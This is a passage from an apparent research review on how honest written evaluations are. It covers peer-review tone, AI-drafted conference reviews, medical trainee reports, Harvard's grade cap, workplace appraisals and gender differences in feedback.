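They also found that papers with more confident reviewers were slightly less likely to be accepted. Each extra point of confidence went with about 11% lower odds of acceptance, which would reduce a 33% chance to about 30%. Confident reviewers may be stricter, or it may be easier to be sure that a paper is bad than that it is good.

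### Signed and anonymous reviews

If fear of retaliation makes reviewers soften their criticism, signed reviews should be milder than anonymous ones. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (Sahakyan and AlShebli, 2025) compares the two at *Nature Communications* and *PLOS ONE*, which let reviewers choose whether to sign. It covers about 80,000 first-round reviews of papers published from 2019 to 2024. Reviewers signed 6% of those at *Nature Communications* and 25% at *PLOS ONE*.

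The language model GPT-4o labelled the tone of each sentence. Researchers whose papers were reviewed agreed with 91% of the labels they checked, and researchers with no connection to the papers agreed with 95%. After adjusting for the journal, the field, the length of the review and various facts about the author, Sahakyan and AlShebli found that signed reviews had 2.1 percentage points more appreciative text (about ten words in a 500-word review) and 1.7 points more constructive text. The difference in critical text was 0.2 points and was not statistically significant.

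This suggests that reviewers who sign add some kindness without removing criticism. However, the adjustments also held the shares of the other tones constant, so the model in effect compared the amount of criticism in signed reviews with that in anonymous reviews that were equally appreciative, constructive and questioning. In a simpler model in the same paper, which used only the signature and the year, signed reviews had about 2.5 points less critical text. That model didn't adjust for differences between the journals, so neither figure is clearly right.

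Reviewers also chose whether to sign. A reviewer who has written a kind review may be more willing to sign it, which would produce the same difference even if signing changed nobody's writing. Both journals publish reviews only of accepted papers, so the study leaves out the harshest reviews, where fear of retaliation should matter most.

Experiments can avoid the problem of reviewers choosing whether to sign. *Transparency in peer review* (O'Brien, Artino and colleagues, 2021) summarises a series of studies by the medical journal *BMJ*, which found no difference in quality between anonymous and signed reviews. The only statistically significant effect was that reviewers were more likely to decline the invitation if they knew that authors would learn their names. The most critical reviewers may be the ones who decline, in which case their criticism is lost. Quality is not the same as tone,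 so the *BMJ* studies don't show whether signing makes reviewers kinder. A separate randomised trial hid reviewers' names from each other, which affects pressure from fellow reviewers rather than from authors.

### What reviewers tell the editor

Many journals let reviewers add confidential comments that only the editor sees. This is the closest ordinary peer review comes to the experiment described above, because the same person writes about the same paper for two audiences.

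O'Brien and colleagues compared reviewers' confidential comments with their comments to authors in 358 reviews for *Perspectives on Medical Education*, a journal whose reviewers know the authors' names but remain anonymous to them. About half of the reviews included confidential comments, which averaged 77 words, compared with 433 for the comments to authors. The researchers looked for differences in the 86 reviews that recommended rejection, because they thought those reviewers had the most reason to say different things in the two sets of comments.

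The researchers reported that reviewers' comments to the editor matched their comments to the authors in content in 80% of these reviews and in tone in 91%. But 38 of the 86 reviewers had written nothing to the editor, and the researchers counted all of those as matches. Among the 48 who did write something, 17 (35%) raised points with the editor that they hadn't raised with the authors, and 7 (15%) used a different tone, which was harsher to the editor in every case.

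Some of the extra points had nothing to do with the paper's quality, such as a question about the journal's rating system. Others were clear cases of softening. One reviewer told the editor that the paper was "not suitable for publication" but gave the authors suggestions for changing it. An author who read only those suggestions might reasonably have expected an invitation to revise. Another reviewer told only the editor, "I don't find the findings meaningful".

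It is hard to say how common such softening is. The 35% covers only reviewers who chose to write to the editor, perhaps because they had something extra to say. The 20% for all 86 reviews is based on the assumption that the other reviewers told the authors everything. Neither figure would reflect any criticism that reviewers left out of both sets of comments.

Confidential comments are not entirely private either, because the editor knows who the reviewer is and may later handle the reviewer's own papers. One reviewer in the study asked the editor to say if the review was too harsh. The Committee on Publication Ethics also advises reviewers to keep their comments to the editor consistent with their comments to authors. The study covers a single journal, and three of the five researchers were editors there. It is better evidence that some reviewers are franker with editors than of how much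 franker they are.

### Reviews drafted by language models

We can no longer safely assume that the person who gave the score also wrote the text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used software from Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, to classify the reviews for ICLR 2026. The software labelled 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. When tested on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it labelled none as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) later found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated, 50 of which Pangram's software had independently flagged.

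Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores. Emi takes this to mean that reviewers are letting AI judge the paper as well as write the review, since a program that only reworded a reviewer's opinion should not change the score. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous to begin with, or less confident. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that the shift to longer, more fluent and more standardised reviews was especially large among reviewers who reported low confidence.

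Sharma and colleagues studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviews with signs of AI assistance scored ordinary papers about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and papers written with AI assistance 0.63 points higher. When the researchers took account of paper quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were lenient to weak papers in general and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so the larger difference was not evidence of favouritism. In the terms of the measurement model, AI assistance in reviewing reduced the slope of the scores.

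The extra leniency can affect decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of ICLR papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one of the two had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if it was borderline.

Reviews written entirely by language models are even more generous. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given these papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. Human scores were 1.5 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones, and GPT-5's were 0.9 points higher. The other two models' scores barely differed between the groups, so subtracting a constant from them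 would not make them useful.

Baumann and colleagues got similar results for 60 papers. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while people gave 4.3. The researchers had told the models to keep "incredibly high standards". The models in both experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may be stricter.

GPT-5 gave higher scores than human reviewers even though it criticized more. Fichtl and colleagues found that its typical review raised 36 concerns, while the typical human review raised 11. This is the opposite of the mismatch in which a reviewer writes a kind report and gives a low score.

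One likely reason is that the models are bad at telling serious problems from trivial ones. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper in its main programme an AI review alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but the system struggled to identify which issues mattered most. A long list of minor complaints can look harsh even alongside a high score.

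Human scores also predict decisions better than AI scores do. Among 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had at least one human review and one AI review, Baumann and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It was 82% for human scores and 71% for AI scores. Part of this gap probably arose because many papers had several human reviews and only one AI review, and an average of several scores is less noisy. Among papers with at least two of each, the gap narrowed to 80% versus 75%. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews they suspected were AI-generated.

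AI assistance complicates Wen's study as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 had substantial AI-modified text. Wen tested the predictions on that year's conference, so some of the pleasant wording that Wen attributes to polite reviewers may have come from AI.

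## How frank are written evaluations of trainees and teachers?

Hospital supervisors have more reason than peer reviewers to soften what they write. Peer reviewers rarely work with the people they evaluate, whereas a supervisor works beside a trainee for weeks, writes a report that the trainee will read, and may need the trainee's goodwill afterwards.

### Supervisors' reports on hospital residents

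Ginsburg and colleagues collected reports on 63 first-year residents in internal medicine at the University of Toronto. Each resident worked in about nine placements during the year, and a senior doctor wrote a report after each one. The researchers compared comments on the highest-rated and lowest-rated residents. They read the comments line by line for Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, then sorted the hedges into the types described by Prince and colleagues.

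The last column of the table, calculated from their percentages, gives the chance that a comment with the feature is about a low-rated resident, assuming equal numbers of comments from each group.

| Feature | Example | Low-rated | High-rated | Chance of low-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic praise | "superstar" | 2% | about 33% | 6% |
| Compliment | "a real pleasure to work with" | 27% | 53% | 34% |
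| Any hedge | "fairly independently" | 94% | 71% | 57% |
| Plausibility shield | "I believe" | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Attribution shield | "looked up to by junior housestaff" | 39% | 23% | 63% |
| Code word | "solid" | 41% | 15% | 73% |

Code words are a better clue to a low rating than hedges, and emphatic praise is the best clue to a high rating. The absence of emphatic praise is much less informative, because about two-thirds of comments on high-rated residents also lacked it. Only 12 of the 637 comment boxes were blunt throughout.

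These figures probably exaggerate how much the wording reveals, because the study left out the residents in the middle, who would be harder to tell apart. One researcher also did most of the coding. Because the reports were anonymous, nobody could ask the supervisors what they had meant, and some who wrote "good" may have meant it literally.

Supervisors may hedge so much partly because residents have some power over them. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that residents evaluate their supervisors too, and those evaluations can affect a supervisor's promotion and pay. Programme directors and appeals committees may also read the supervisors' reports, and a phrase like "As far as I have been able to observe" protects a supervisor who turns out to disagree with everyone else.

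### When readers don't share the code

A code word works only if the writer and the reader both know the code. Doctors can rank residents quite consistently from comments alone, which suggests that many doctors know it. But in *Moving Beyond “Outstanding”*, a study of the summaries that medical schools write about their students, directors of neurology training programmes complained that "outstanding", "excellent" and "very good" mean different things at different institutions. One said that "good" was "one of the worst things that you can say". Some worried that evaluators might not know a code existed, in which case a supervisor who meant "good" literally could damage a student's prospects.

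Ginsburg and colleagues note that courses for supervisors recommend commenting on both strengths and weaknesses, but that other doctors often read such balance as a sign of poor performance. A supervisor who follows this advice for an excellent resident may seem to be hinting at problems.

### Polite criticism can still be specific

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, the experiment with general practice supervisors described earlier, also measured how specific the feedback was. The researchers divided each supervisor's comments into separate ideas and found that 88% of the negative ideas were specific, compared with 44% of the positive ones. Supervisors often praised residents with phrases like "good job", but when they criticized, they usually identified what had gone wrong. A comment like "You could perhaps have considered a blood clot in the lung"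 is hedged but still identifies the specific mistake.

The supervisors were polite more often in negative feedback than in positive feedback, but this may be partly because the researchers counted "could have" as a hedge. The phrase is a natural way to describe something that a resident failed to do, but it has little use in praise. Even so, the supervisors were polite in half of their criticism although the residents were fictitious and had no feelings to spare, so some of the politeness was presumably habit.

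The experiment also shows that a frank evaluation can be wrong. Each case had two endings, one where the patient recovered and one where the patient came to harm, but the resident's reasoning was the same in both. Supervisors gave the reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the patient came to harm. Removing all the politeness from the feedback would not correct this error, because it was in the supervisors' judgement.

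Supervisors also soften criticism in conversation. *Using conversation analysis to explore feedback on resident performance* (Duitsman, van Braak and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of eight meetings between Dutch programme directors and residents. The directors had all taken a two-day course that included practice in giving feedback, but they tended to play down criticism, even when it came from the residents themselves. In one meeting, a resident concluded that his behaviour was to blame for complaints about him. The director disagreed and said the staff who complained were part of the problem.

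### Failure to fail

Medical educators use the phrase "failure to fail" for cases where an assessor passes a trainee whose performance the assessor privately considers unsatisfactory. In these cases, the assessor distorts the score as well as the written comments.

In the survey of Australian dermatologists reported in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, six of the 48 who answered the question (12.5%) admitted that they had failed to fail a trainee in the previous year, and eight of 45 (18%) admitted giving a higher rating than the trainee deserved. With so few answers, the true rate of failing to fail among similar assessors could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 25%. The survey dates from 2016, and fewer than half of the eligible assessors responded.

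The 12.5% is a share of assessors, not of failing trainees. Many of the 48 assessors probably had no trainee that year who deserved to fail. If only half of them had one, a quarter of the assessors who faced the decision avoided it.

The same paper cites a simulation in which 17.7% of assessors passed a performance that experts considered clearly unsatisfactory. These assessors didn't know the trainee and didn't have to deliver the result, so they had little reason to be polite. Some may have sincerely thought the performance was good enough.

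Discomfort seems to play a part. The dermatologists rated how uncomfortable they would feel in 20 situations, from 1 (no discomfort) to 5 (high discomfort). Giving feedback to a trainee who was doing well averaged 1.21, while warning a trainee of possible removal from the programme averaged 3.71. Across all the situations, those who had passed a trainee against their better judgement averaged 3.38, and the others averaged 2.35. But the higher figure comes from only six people, and the experience may have made them more uncomfortable.

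Procedures can also discourage assessors from failing trainees. For *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 supervisors at the University of Ottawa, who described four areas of the evaluation process that made it harder to report poor performance. Other researchers mention uncertainty about what to document, the work of designing a remedial plan, and the prospect that the trainee will challenge the result.

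All these pressures push scores towards the top of the scale. Yuan, Nee and colleagues reported that more than 70% of the ratings given to trainee kidney specialists in one programme in 2010 and 2011 were "superior" on a nine-point scale. Even if the trainees were very good, a programme director could hardly have used those ratings to tell them apart.

### Students evaluating one another

Students have no authority over their classmates, but they soften feedback too. In *Please don't expose me*, Arafa and Ali (2026) interviewed 18 health students at King Faisal University in Saudi Arabia about the comments they exchanged after presentations. Students described making only one suggestion when the presenter looked nervous and being more direct with confident classmates. Some praised others in the hope of being praised in return.

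Friendship could make feedback franker or gentler. One student would tell a friend that her objectives did not match her results, but would tell anyone else that the presentation was "overall good". Other students were gentler with friends. In the measurement model, the shift would then depend on who was evaluating whom, so even a reader who knew how kind a student usually was could rank two presentations in the wrong order.

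Many of the 18 Saudi students preferred written or anonymous comments. "When it is written, people tell the truth," one said. However, only four had experienced written comments collected by the instructor, and the researchers did not compare what students wrote with what they privately thought. The earlier experiment on bad news found no difference between face-to-face contact, text messages and email. The two results may be compatible, since that experiment varied the channel, while the students were mostly worried about the audience.

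### Do generous grades buy better teaching evaluations?

At many universities, students also evaluate their teachers, so each side has some power over the other. A teacher who expects students to reward high grades with high ratings has an incentive to give high grades.

*A Feedback and Evaluation System That Provokes* cites a study of surgical training in which residents retaliated when they knew which teachers had given them low scores. It also describes faculty who inflate scores hoping to get good evaluations in return.

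Harvard's data suggest a much weaker effect. In *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (2025), the dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, reports an internal analysis in which grades only weakly predicted students' ratings of their instructors, and workload did not predict them at all. Faculty nonetheless believed that both mattered. They had voted in 2008 to make course evaluations compulsory, and instructors without tenure now fear that low ratings will harm their careers. The belief can raise grades even if it is mistaken, because faculty act on it.

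The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A resident can trace a low score to one named supervisor and respond to that person, while most Harvard students have little to retaliate against. If nearly every course gives high grades, grades also vary too little to predict ratings well. Suppose each extra grade point added half a point to a course's rating. Two courses with average grades of 3.7 and 3.9 would differ by only 0.1 in their ratings, which would be easy to miss among the other differences between courses. But an instructor who cut the average grade from 3.8 to 3.0 would lose 0.4 rating points. A weak correlation at Harvard is therefore little reassurance to an instructor considering grading much more strictly than their colleagues.

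A strong correlation between grades and ratings would be ambiguous too, because a good teacher may earn high ratings and also help students produce better work. A university could separate this effect from that of generous grading by randomly assigning students to sections with the same teaching and examination but stricter or more generous grading. If students in the generously graded sections rated their teachers more highly, better learning could not be the reason.

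### Grade inflation at Harvard

University grades are the clearest case of a compressed scale. Claybaugh reports that A's made up 24% of all grades at Harvard in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. If A-minuses are included, almost 85% of letter grades are now in the A range, according to *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) by Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading.

Near the top of the scale, small chance differences in grades decide who wins honours. In 2025, the highest honours, *summa cum laude*, required a grade average of 3.989 out of 4. On the usual scale, where an A-minus is worth 3.67, a student with 32 grades could get only one A-minus and still qualify. The subcommittee argues that the remaining differences between averages are mostly noise in the grading. Compression also affects which courses students take. Claybaugh found that students afraid of a single A-minus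 avoided courses they would have found more interesting, which made their averages even more alike.

Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty, including the directors of undergraduate studies and those teaching large introductory courses. About half said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. This is direct evidence that the grades faculty give differ from their own judgement of the work, although the faculty surveyed may not be typical and may overstate how strict their private standards are.

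They gave other reasons besides kindness. Departments compete for students because higher enrolments can bring more teaching jobs and faculty positions. A strict grader risks losing students to a generous one. Students also dispute their grades. The university had urged faculty to remember that many students were struggling, and one teacher described "a radical shift from providing critical feedback to providing emotional support".

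The competition for students creates what the subcommittee calls a collective-action problem. Every instructor might prefer that all grades were lower and more informative, but an instructor who grades lower alone loses enrolments and barely changes what a Harvard A means. Grades can therefore keep rising without anyone wanting them to, and online ratings can drift upward in a similar way.

### Inflation or better work?

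More A's would not be inflation if students were doing better work. There is some evidence that they are trying harder. Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours a week on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But Claybaugh points out that reading scores for American high-school seniors fell between 2015 and 2024, and that faculty in some subjects have cut their reading lists. This evidence does not settle whether students' work has improved, because hours measure effort rather than quality, and national scores may not reflect the abilities of students at such a selective university.

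The timing of the changes is stronger evidence that grading standards shifted. Grades jumped during the year of remote teaching, when faculty relaxed their requirements. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reported that the share of A's fell by nearly 7 percentage points after Claybaugh's October 2025 report criticised grade inflation. The quality of students' work is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly, so changes in standards must explain at least part of the movement in grades.

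This evidence is harder to interpret because Claybaugh had also encouraged faculty to return to in-class exams, partly in response to generative AI. Students who could no longer use AI might earn lower grades even if the standard stayed the same. We also can't tell from the timing how much of the long rise from 24% to 60% was inflation.

Some of the rise reflects a change in what grades measure. Many faculty replaced major examinations with frequent small assignments, and several told Claybaugh that these rewarded effort better than they tested performance. A few faculty give an A to anyone who completes all the work. Such an A may be an honest report of effort, but it will mislead an employer who reads it as a sign of exceptional ability.

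The subcommittee has an argument for fewer A's that applies whether or not students' work has improved. Harvard's rules reserve the A for "extraordinary distinction", which the subcommittee takes to be a comparison with other students, so it thinks the standard for an A should rise if everyone improves. This is a good argument if an A is meant to identify the best students. But if the same share of students always gets A's, nobody can tell from the grades whether this year's chemistry graduates understand more chemistry than those of 2005.

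### Capping the top grade

Claybaugh's account of earlier reforms is discouraging. Yale gave its faculty data about grades, but grades stayed high. Cornell and Dartmouth printed the median grade for each course on transcripts, but this persuaded only the most dedicated students to take harder courses. Princeton and Wellesley limited the number of A's, and within ten years the faculty at both had voted to remove the limits.

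In February 2026, Harvard's subcommittee proposed limiting A's in each course to 20% of the students, plus four more. This would allow 6 A's in a class of 10 and 24 in a class of 100. The subcommittee expected A's to fall to about 34% of grades overall. The proposal would not limit A-minuses.

It also proposed using average percentile rank instead of grade averages to decide honours and prizes. In a course with n students, a student's percentile rank is

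percentile rank = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

where r is the student's position counting from the bottom, and students with equal grades share the average of their positions. Suppose that 12 students in a class of 20 get A's and the other 8 get A-minuses. The A students occupy positions 9 to 20, which average 14.5, so each has a percentile rank of 13.5/19, or 71%. If only 4 students had received A's, each would have had 92%. An A therefore counts for less when an instructor gives more of them. Instructors can also submit their original marks, which would separate students who received the same letter.

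Faculty approved the cap by 458 votes to 201 and the percentile ranking by 498 to 157, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Both changes take effect in autumn 2027. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading their courses only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

The main objection is that classes differ in ability. The editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, argues in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard need not produce a common distribution of grades. For example, a student near the bottom of Mathematics 55, a notoriously selective course, might be near the top of another. Percentile ranks have the same weakness, because they remove real differences in ability between classes along with differences in generosity between instructors.

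The cap is already affecting courses. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that Claybaugh urged faculty to follow it a year early, and that music and other performance classes are adopting more concrete criteria or considering giving up letter grades. The philosopher Susanna Rinard voted for the cap after seeing the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rise from 30% to 66% in a decade. Her *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) describes trying to design assessments that stay within the limit while letting everyone who does excellent work earn an A-minus.

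Rinard's aim is reasonable, but if every instructor shares it and is generous about what counts as excellent, grades could cluster at A-minus instead. The same pressures from students and colleagues would remain, and the cap does not limit A-minuses. Other universities may soon face the same problem. *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that Yale was debating its own cap in November 2026.

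## How frank are performance appraisals and reference letters?

A manager's appraisal can affect an employee's pay, and the manager usually has to keep working with that employee afterwards. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) lists several reasons a manager might give a higher rating than the work deserves. The manager may want to avoid delivering bad news, secure a pay rise for someone they like, encourage loyalty or motivate a weak performer. Managers also sometimes rate people too low, for example to punish a rebellious subordinate who does good work. Frank appraisals help the employee to improve and the company to decide whom to promote, but the manager bears most of the drawbacks and gets only part of the benefit.

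### Ratings that decide pay

If these motives matter, managers should rate more generously when a rating decides pay or promotion than when it is used for research or to help the employee improve. Psychologists proposed this in 1951, but later studies split about evenly for and against it. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of 57,775.

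Ratings for purposes like pay were an average of 0.25 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38), or 0.2 points on a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. Jawahar and Williams's headline figure is 0.32 because they adjusted for random error, which spreads ratings out and makes any gap smaller relative to the spread.

The effect was larger when the ratings had real consequences. The table gives the adjusted differences in standard deviations.

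| Higher stakes | Effect | Lower stakes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 | Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Working managers | 0.50 | Students | 0.22 |
| Bosses rating subordinates | 0.40 | Subordinates rating bosses | 0.09 |
| People observed in person | 0.41 | People on videotape | −0.04 |

These four confirmations are not independent, since a study of working managers is also likely to be set in a real workplace. Some of the groups are also small, with six laboratory studies and only two that used videotape.

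The direction of the average effect is more certain than its size. Three studies from 1951, 1953 and 1973 supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. Weighting by sample size would have raised the unadjusted average from 0.25 to 0.40. They estimate that the true effect in different settings could range from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some workplaces managers may be stricter when pay is at stake. They calculate that 528 missing studies with no effect would be needed to bring the average close to zero, but by the same formula 33 would lower it to 0.10.

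If managers added the same amount to everyone's rating, hiring tests would predict the ratings just as well, but compression or extra noise would weaken the predictions. Jawahar and Williams cite a meta-analysis in which job interviews correlated at 0.47 with ratings made for research and 0.36 with ratings made for administrative decisions. But two intelligence tests correlated more strongly with the administrative ratings (0.83, against 0.57 for research), and personality tests showed almost no difference (0.15 for research and 0.18 for administrative decisions). The 0.83 comes from only 581 people. So it is unclear whether ratings that decide pay contain less information or are just higher.

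### How much of a rating reflects the rater?

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers in two datasets. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The researchers then estimated what accounted for the variation in the ratings.

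| Source of the differences | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% |
| The performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

Most of the remainder reflected small differences between the perspectives of bosses and subordinates.

The 62% measures rater effects, which can have causes other than leniency. Hoffman (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, explains that a rater effect is present when one rater's scores rise and fall together but don't match other raters' scores. A lenient rater would produce this pattern. So would a rater whose good general impression of a manager raised every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The raters may also have seen different things. One supervisor might know how an employee treats clients, while another has only seen the same employee organise deliveries.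 Hoffman notes that researchers often assume the rater effect is bias.

The figure is also unaffected by leniency that all raters share equally. Suppose three employees deserve 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and every manager rates them 3, 4 and 5. Each rating is a point too high, but the ratings differ from one another as much as accurate ones would.

Compressing ratings can increase the share of their variance that comes from raters, even if raters disagree no more than before. Suppose differences in performance and differences between raters each contribute a variance of 4, or half the total. If managers then halve the rating gaps between good and bad performers, the variance from performance falls to 1, because variance depends on the square of the gaps. The raters' share rises from 50% to 80%.

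To separate leniency from the rest of the rater effect, researchers need raters who have each assessed several people. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, uses such data from a British manufacturer, where 244 supervisors rated 392 managers. Depending on how the researchers combined the ratings, a supervisor's general leniency or severity accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, and a supervisor's particular view of the individual employee for 26% to 34%. The employee's general performance accounted for 29% to 50%.

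Supervisors differ in leniency, but they disagree more about particular people. Some of that disagreement may be favouritism and some may be real knowledge. Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate the part that reflects real knowledge using assessment centres, where candidates complete several standard exercises. About 34% to 38% of the variance there came from raters noticing differences in how candidates performed across exercises. This is only a rough guide to ordinary offices, where nobody controls which parts of an employee's work each supervisor sees.

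It is also hard to predict which raters will be lenient. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, expected high performers to rate others more strictly, but data from a multinational healthcare organisation did not support this. Employees who rated themselves highly were slightly more lenient.

### Comparing comments with a private grade

Benoît, Perry and Reuben's *Performance-Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment much like the one proposed earlier for peer review. The researchers ran it in 2022 with 847 writers and 1,560 evaluators in the UK. Each writer wrote a short essay about a picture. Each evaluator graded ten essays from 1 to 5 and then wrote comments on one of them. The writers never saw the individual grades. The researchers told 123 evaluators that their comments would be confidential, and the other 1,437 that the writer would read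 them.

GPT-3.5 scored the tone of the comments from −1 to 1. Comments that the writer would read were 0.36 standard deviations more positive than confidential comments on essays with the same grade. For essays graded 1 or 2, the tone averaged about 0.0 in comments to the writer and −0.4 in confidential comments. For essays graded 4 or 5, the tone hardly differed.

When an essay's grade rose by one standard deviation, the tone rose by 0.93 standard deviations in confidential comments but by only 0.60 in comments to the writer. This is the reduced slope from the measurement model. It was about a third smaller because evaluators were kinder about weak essays when the writer would read their comments.

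That estimate should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the researchers asked the confidential group to explain their grade, but asked the other group to tell the writer how well they had done. Explaining why an essay got a 3 may lead people to list its faults, even if they don't want to be harsh. Second, evaluators earned a £0.50 bonus whenever their grade matched the one that other evaluators most often gave, so some grades may partly reflect guesses about what others would think.

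### Do women receive kinder feedback?

The psychologists Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas tested whether people soften criticism more for women. Stewart-Williams (2025) describes the design in *Women Are Judged More Positively at Work Than Men*. Students first rated two poor essays on scales from 0 to 100, knowing only the writers' initials. The researchers then asked them to give feedback directly to the writers, now named as Sarah and Andrew, by rating the essays again on the same scales and adding comments. HRM Online reports in *Women receive ‘kinder’ feedback at work (and it’s hurting their careers)* that 68 students took part.

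In *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020), students rated essays privately before they knew the writers' sex, then gave feedback to the writers, named Sarah and Andrew. Sarah's grade rose by nearly a full letter between the private rating and the feedback, while Andrew's did not change significantly. The students also made more positive comments to Sarah. A comparison of men's and women's appraisals at work has no such earlier rating. But the students learned the writer's name at the same time as they learned that the writer would see their feedback. Some may have sincerely thought better of the essay once they believed a woman had written it, which would be a biased judgement rather than a white lie.

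In another of Jampol and Zayas's studies, participants read feedback to an underperforming employee and guessed the employee's sex. They overwhelmingly guessed that an employee who had been told a white lie was a woman. This is evidence of people's expectations, which could be wrong.

A later study by Leah Sheppard, Tiffany Trzebiatowski and Joshua Prasad examined one possible cause of inflated feedback to women, the evaluator's fear of seeming prejudiced. According to PsyPost, 486 people read about an employee's poor performance without learning the employee's sex and chose the most honest of six pieces of feedback. A week later, they read the same description with a man's or a woman's name, assigned at random, and chose again. Those given a woman's name inflated their feedback more. People who felt more social pressure to avoid prejudice were more protective towards women, and more protective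 people tended to inflate their feedback more. Washington State University's *Fear of appearing prejudiced can inhibit accurate performance feedback to women* (2024) calls this attitude "protective paternalism", a belief that women need careful handling.

Randomly assigning the names gives good evidence that sex affected the choice. The evidence that pressure to avoid prejudice was the cause is weaker, because the experiment did not vary that pressure. The fear of seeming prejudiced seems realistic. In a supplementary study, people who read about a manager criticising an employee were more likely to blame the criticism on the manager's prejudice if the employee was a woman.

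INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* attributes the kinder reviews to a stereotype that women are warmer. If managers are instead kinder because they fear an accusation, anonymity should reduce the difference between women's and men's reviews more than if the stereotype is the cause.

Sheppard and colleagues also compared the text and star ratings of 315 album reviews in *Rolling Stone*. Reviews of female musicians contained 10% more positive text than reviews of male musicians with the same number of stars. The stars are also public, so they may not show the critic's private opinion. The researchers did not assign musicians to critics at random, and differences in genre or fame could affect the wording.

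Benoît and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it. Evaluators saw a clearly male or female alias for each writer. At the same grade, comments to women were 0.08 standard deviations more positive than comments to men (standard error 0.05). This difference was not statistically significant, and the true difference is unlikely to be much above 0.18. Other evaluators assessed the same essays without seeing the aliases, and the tone of their comments did not differ significantly from that of the first group for either sex.

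This experiment is much larger than Jampol and Zayas's, but it is not a direct replication. Jampol and Zayas's students believed they were in a live chat with the writer, while Benoît and colleagues' evaluators left comments for a stranger to read later. Benoît and colleagues' evaluators also sent no scores, so the experiment could not reproduce the jump in Sarah's grade. Benoît and colleagues suggest that live contact could explain the different results, though they did not test this. Sheppard's participants had no live contact either, so it can't explain everything.

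In real workplaces, any advantage in ratings seems to depend on race as well as sex. In *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025) found that managers generally rated White women above men, and people of colour below White employees. Without a separate measure of performance, we can't tell whether each gap reflects inflated ratings, unfairly low ratings or real differences in performance.

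Women plausibly receive kinder feedback in some settings, but it would be a mistake to mark down every woman's appraisal by a fixed amount to correct for this. An AI system that learns from such appraisals could also learn any difference in how kindly managers write about women and men.

### Comments and numbers

Many companies have replaced numerical appraisals with written ones. Benoît and colleagues note that General Electric did so for its 300,000 employees in 2016. Employees may like this change whether or not it makes appraisals franker.

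Researchers at Cornell University showed 1,600 US workers feedback as numbers, as text or as both. Workers generally thought text alone was the fairest, except when the feedback was extremely positive or affected pay, according to CFO's *Performance Reviews Under a Microscope* (2024). HR Dive reports that they also found text clearer about how to improve. These findings don't show that text is more accurate. People may prefer it partly because it makes bad news less obvious than a low number does. The exception for extremely positive feedback fits this explanation, since employees with excellent ratings have no reason to want them made less clear.

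Managers' comments can be kinder than their ratings. *Examining Rating Source Differences in Narrative Performance Feedback* (Doyle, 2018) cites a study of 667 appraisals in which supervisors' comments were overwhelmingly positive and often contradicted the ratings. In Doyle's own study of 8,967 comments on 200 managers and directors, supervisors wrote better comments than peers or subordinates did. However, Doyle counted favourable wording as one sign of quality, along with length, specific detail and goals, so a flattering comment could score well without being frank.

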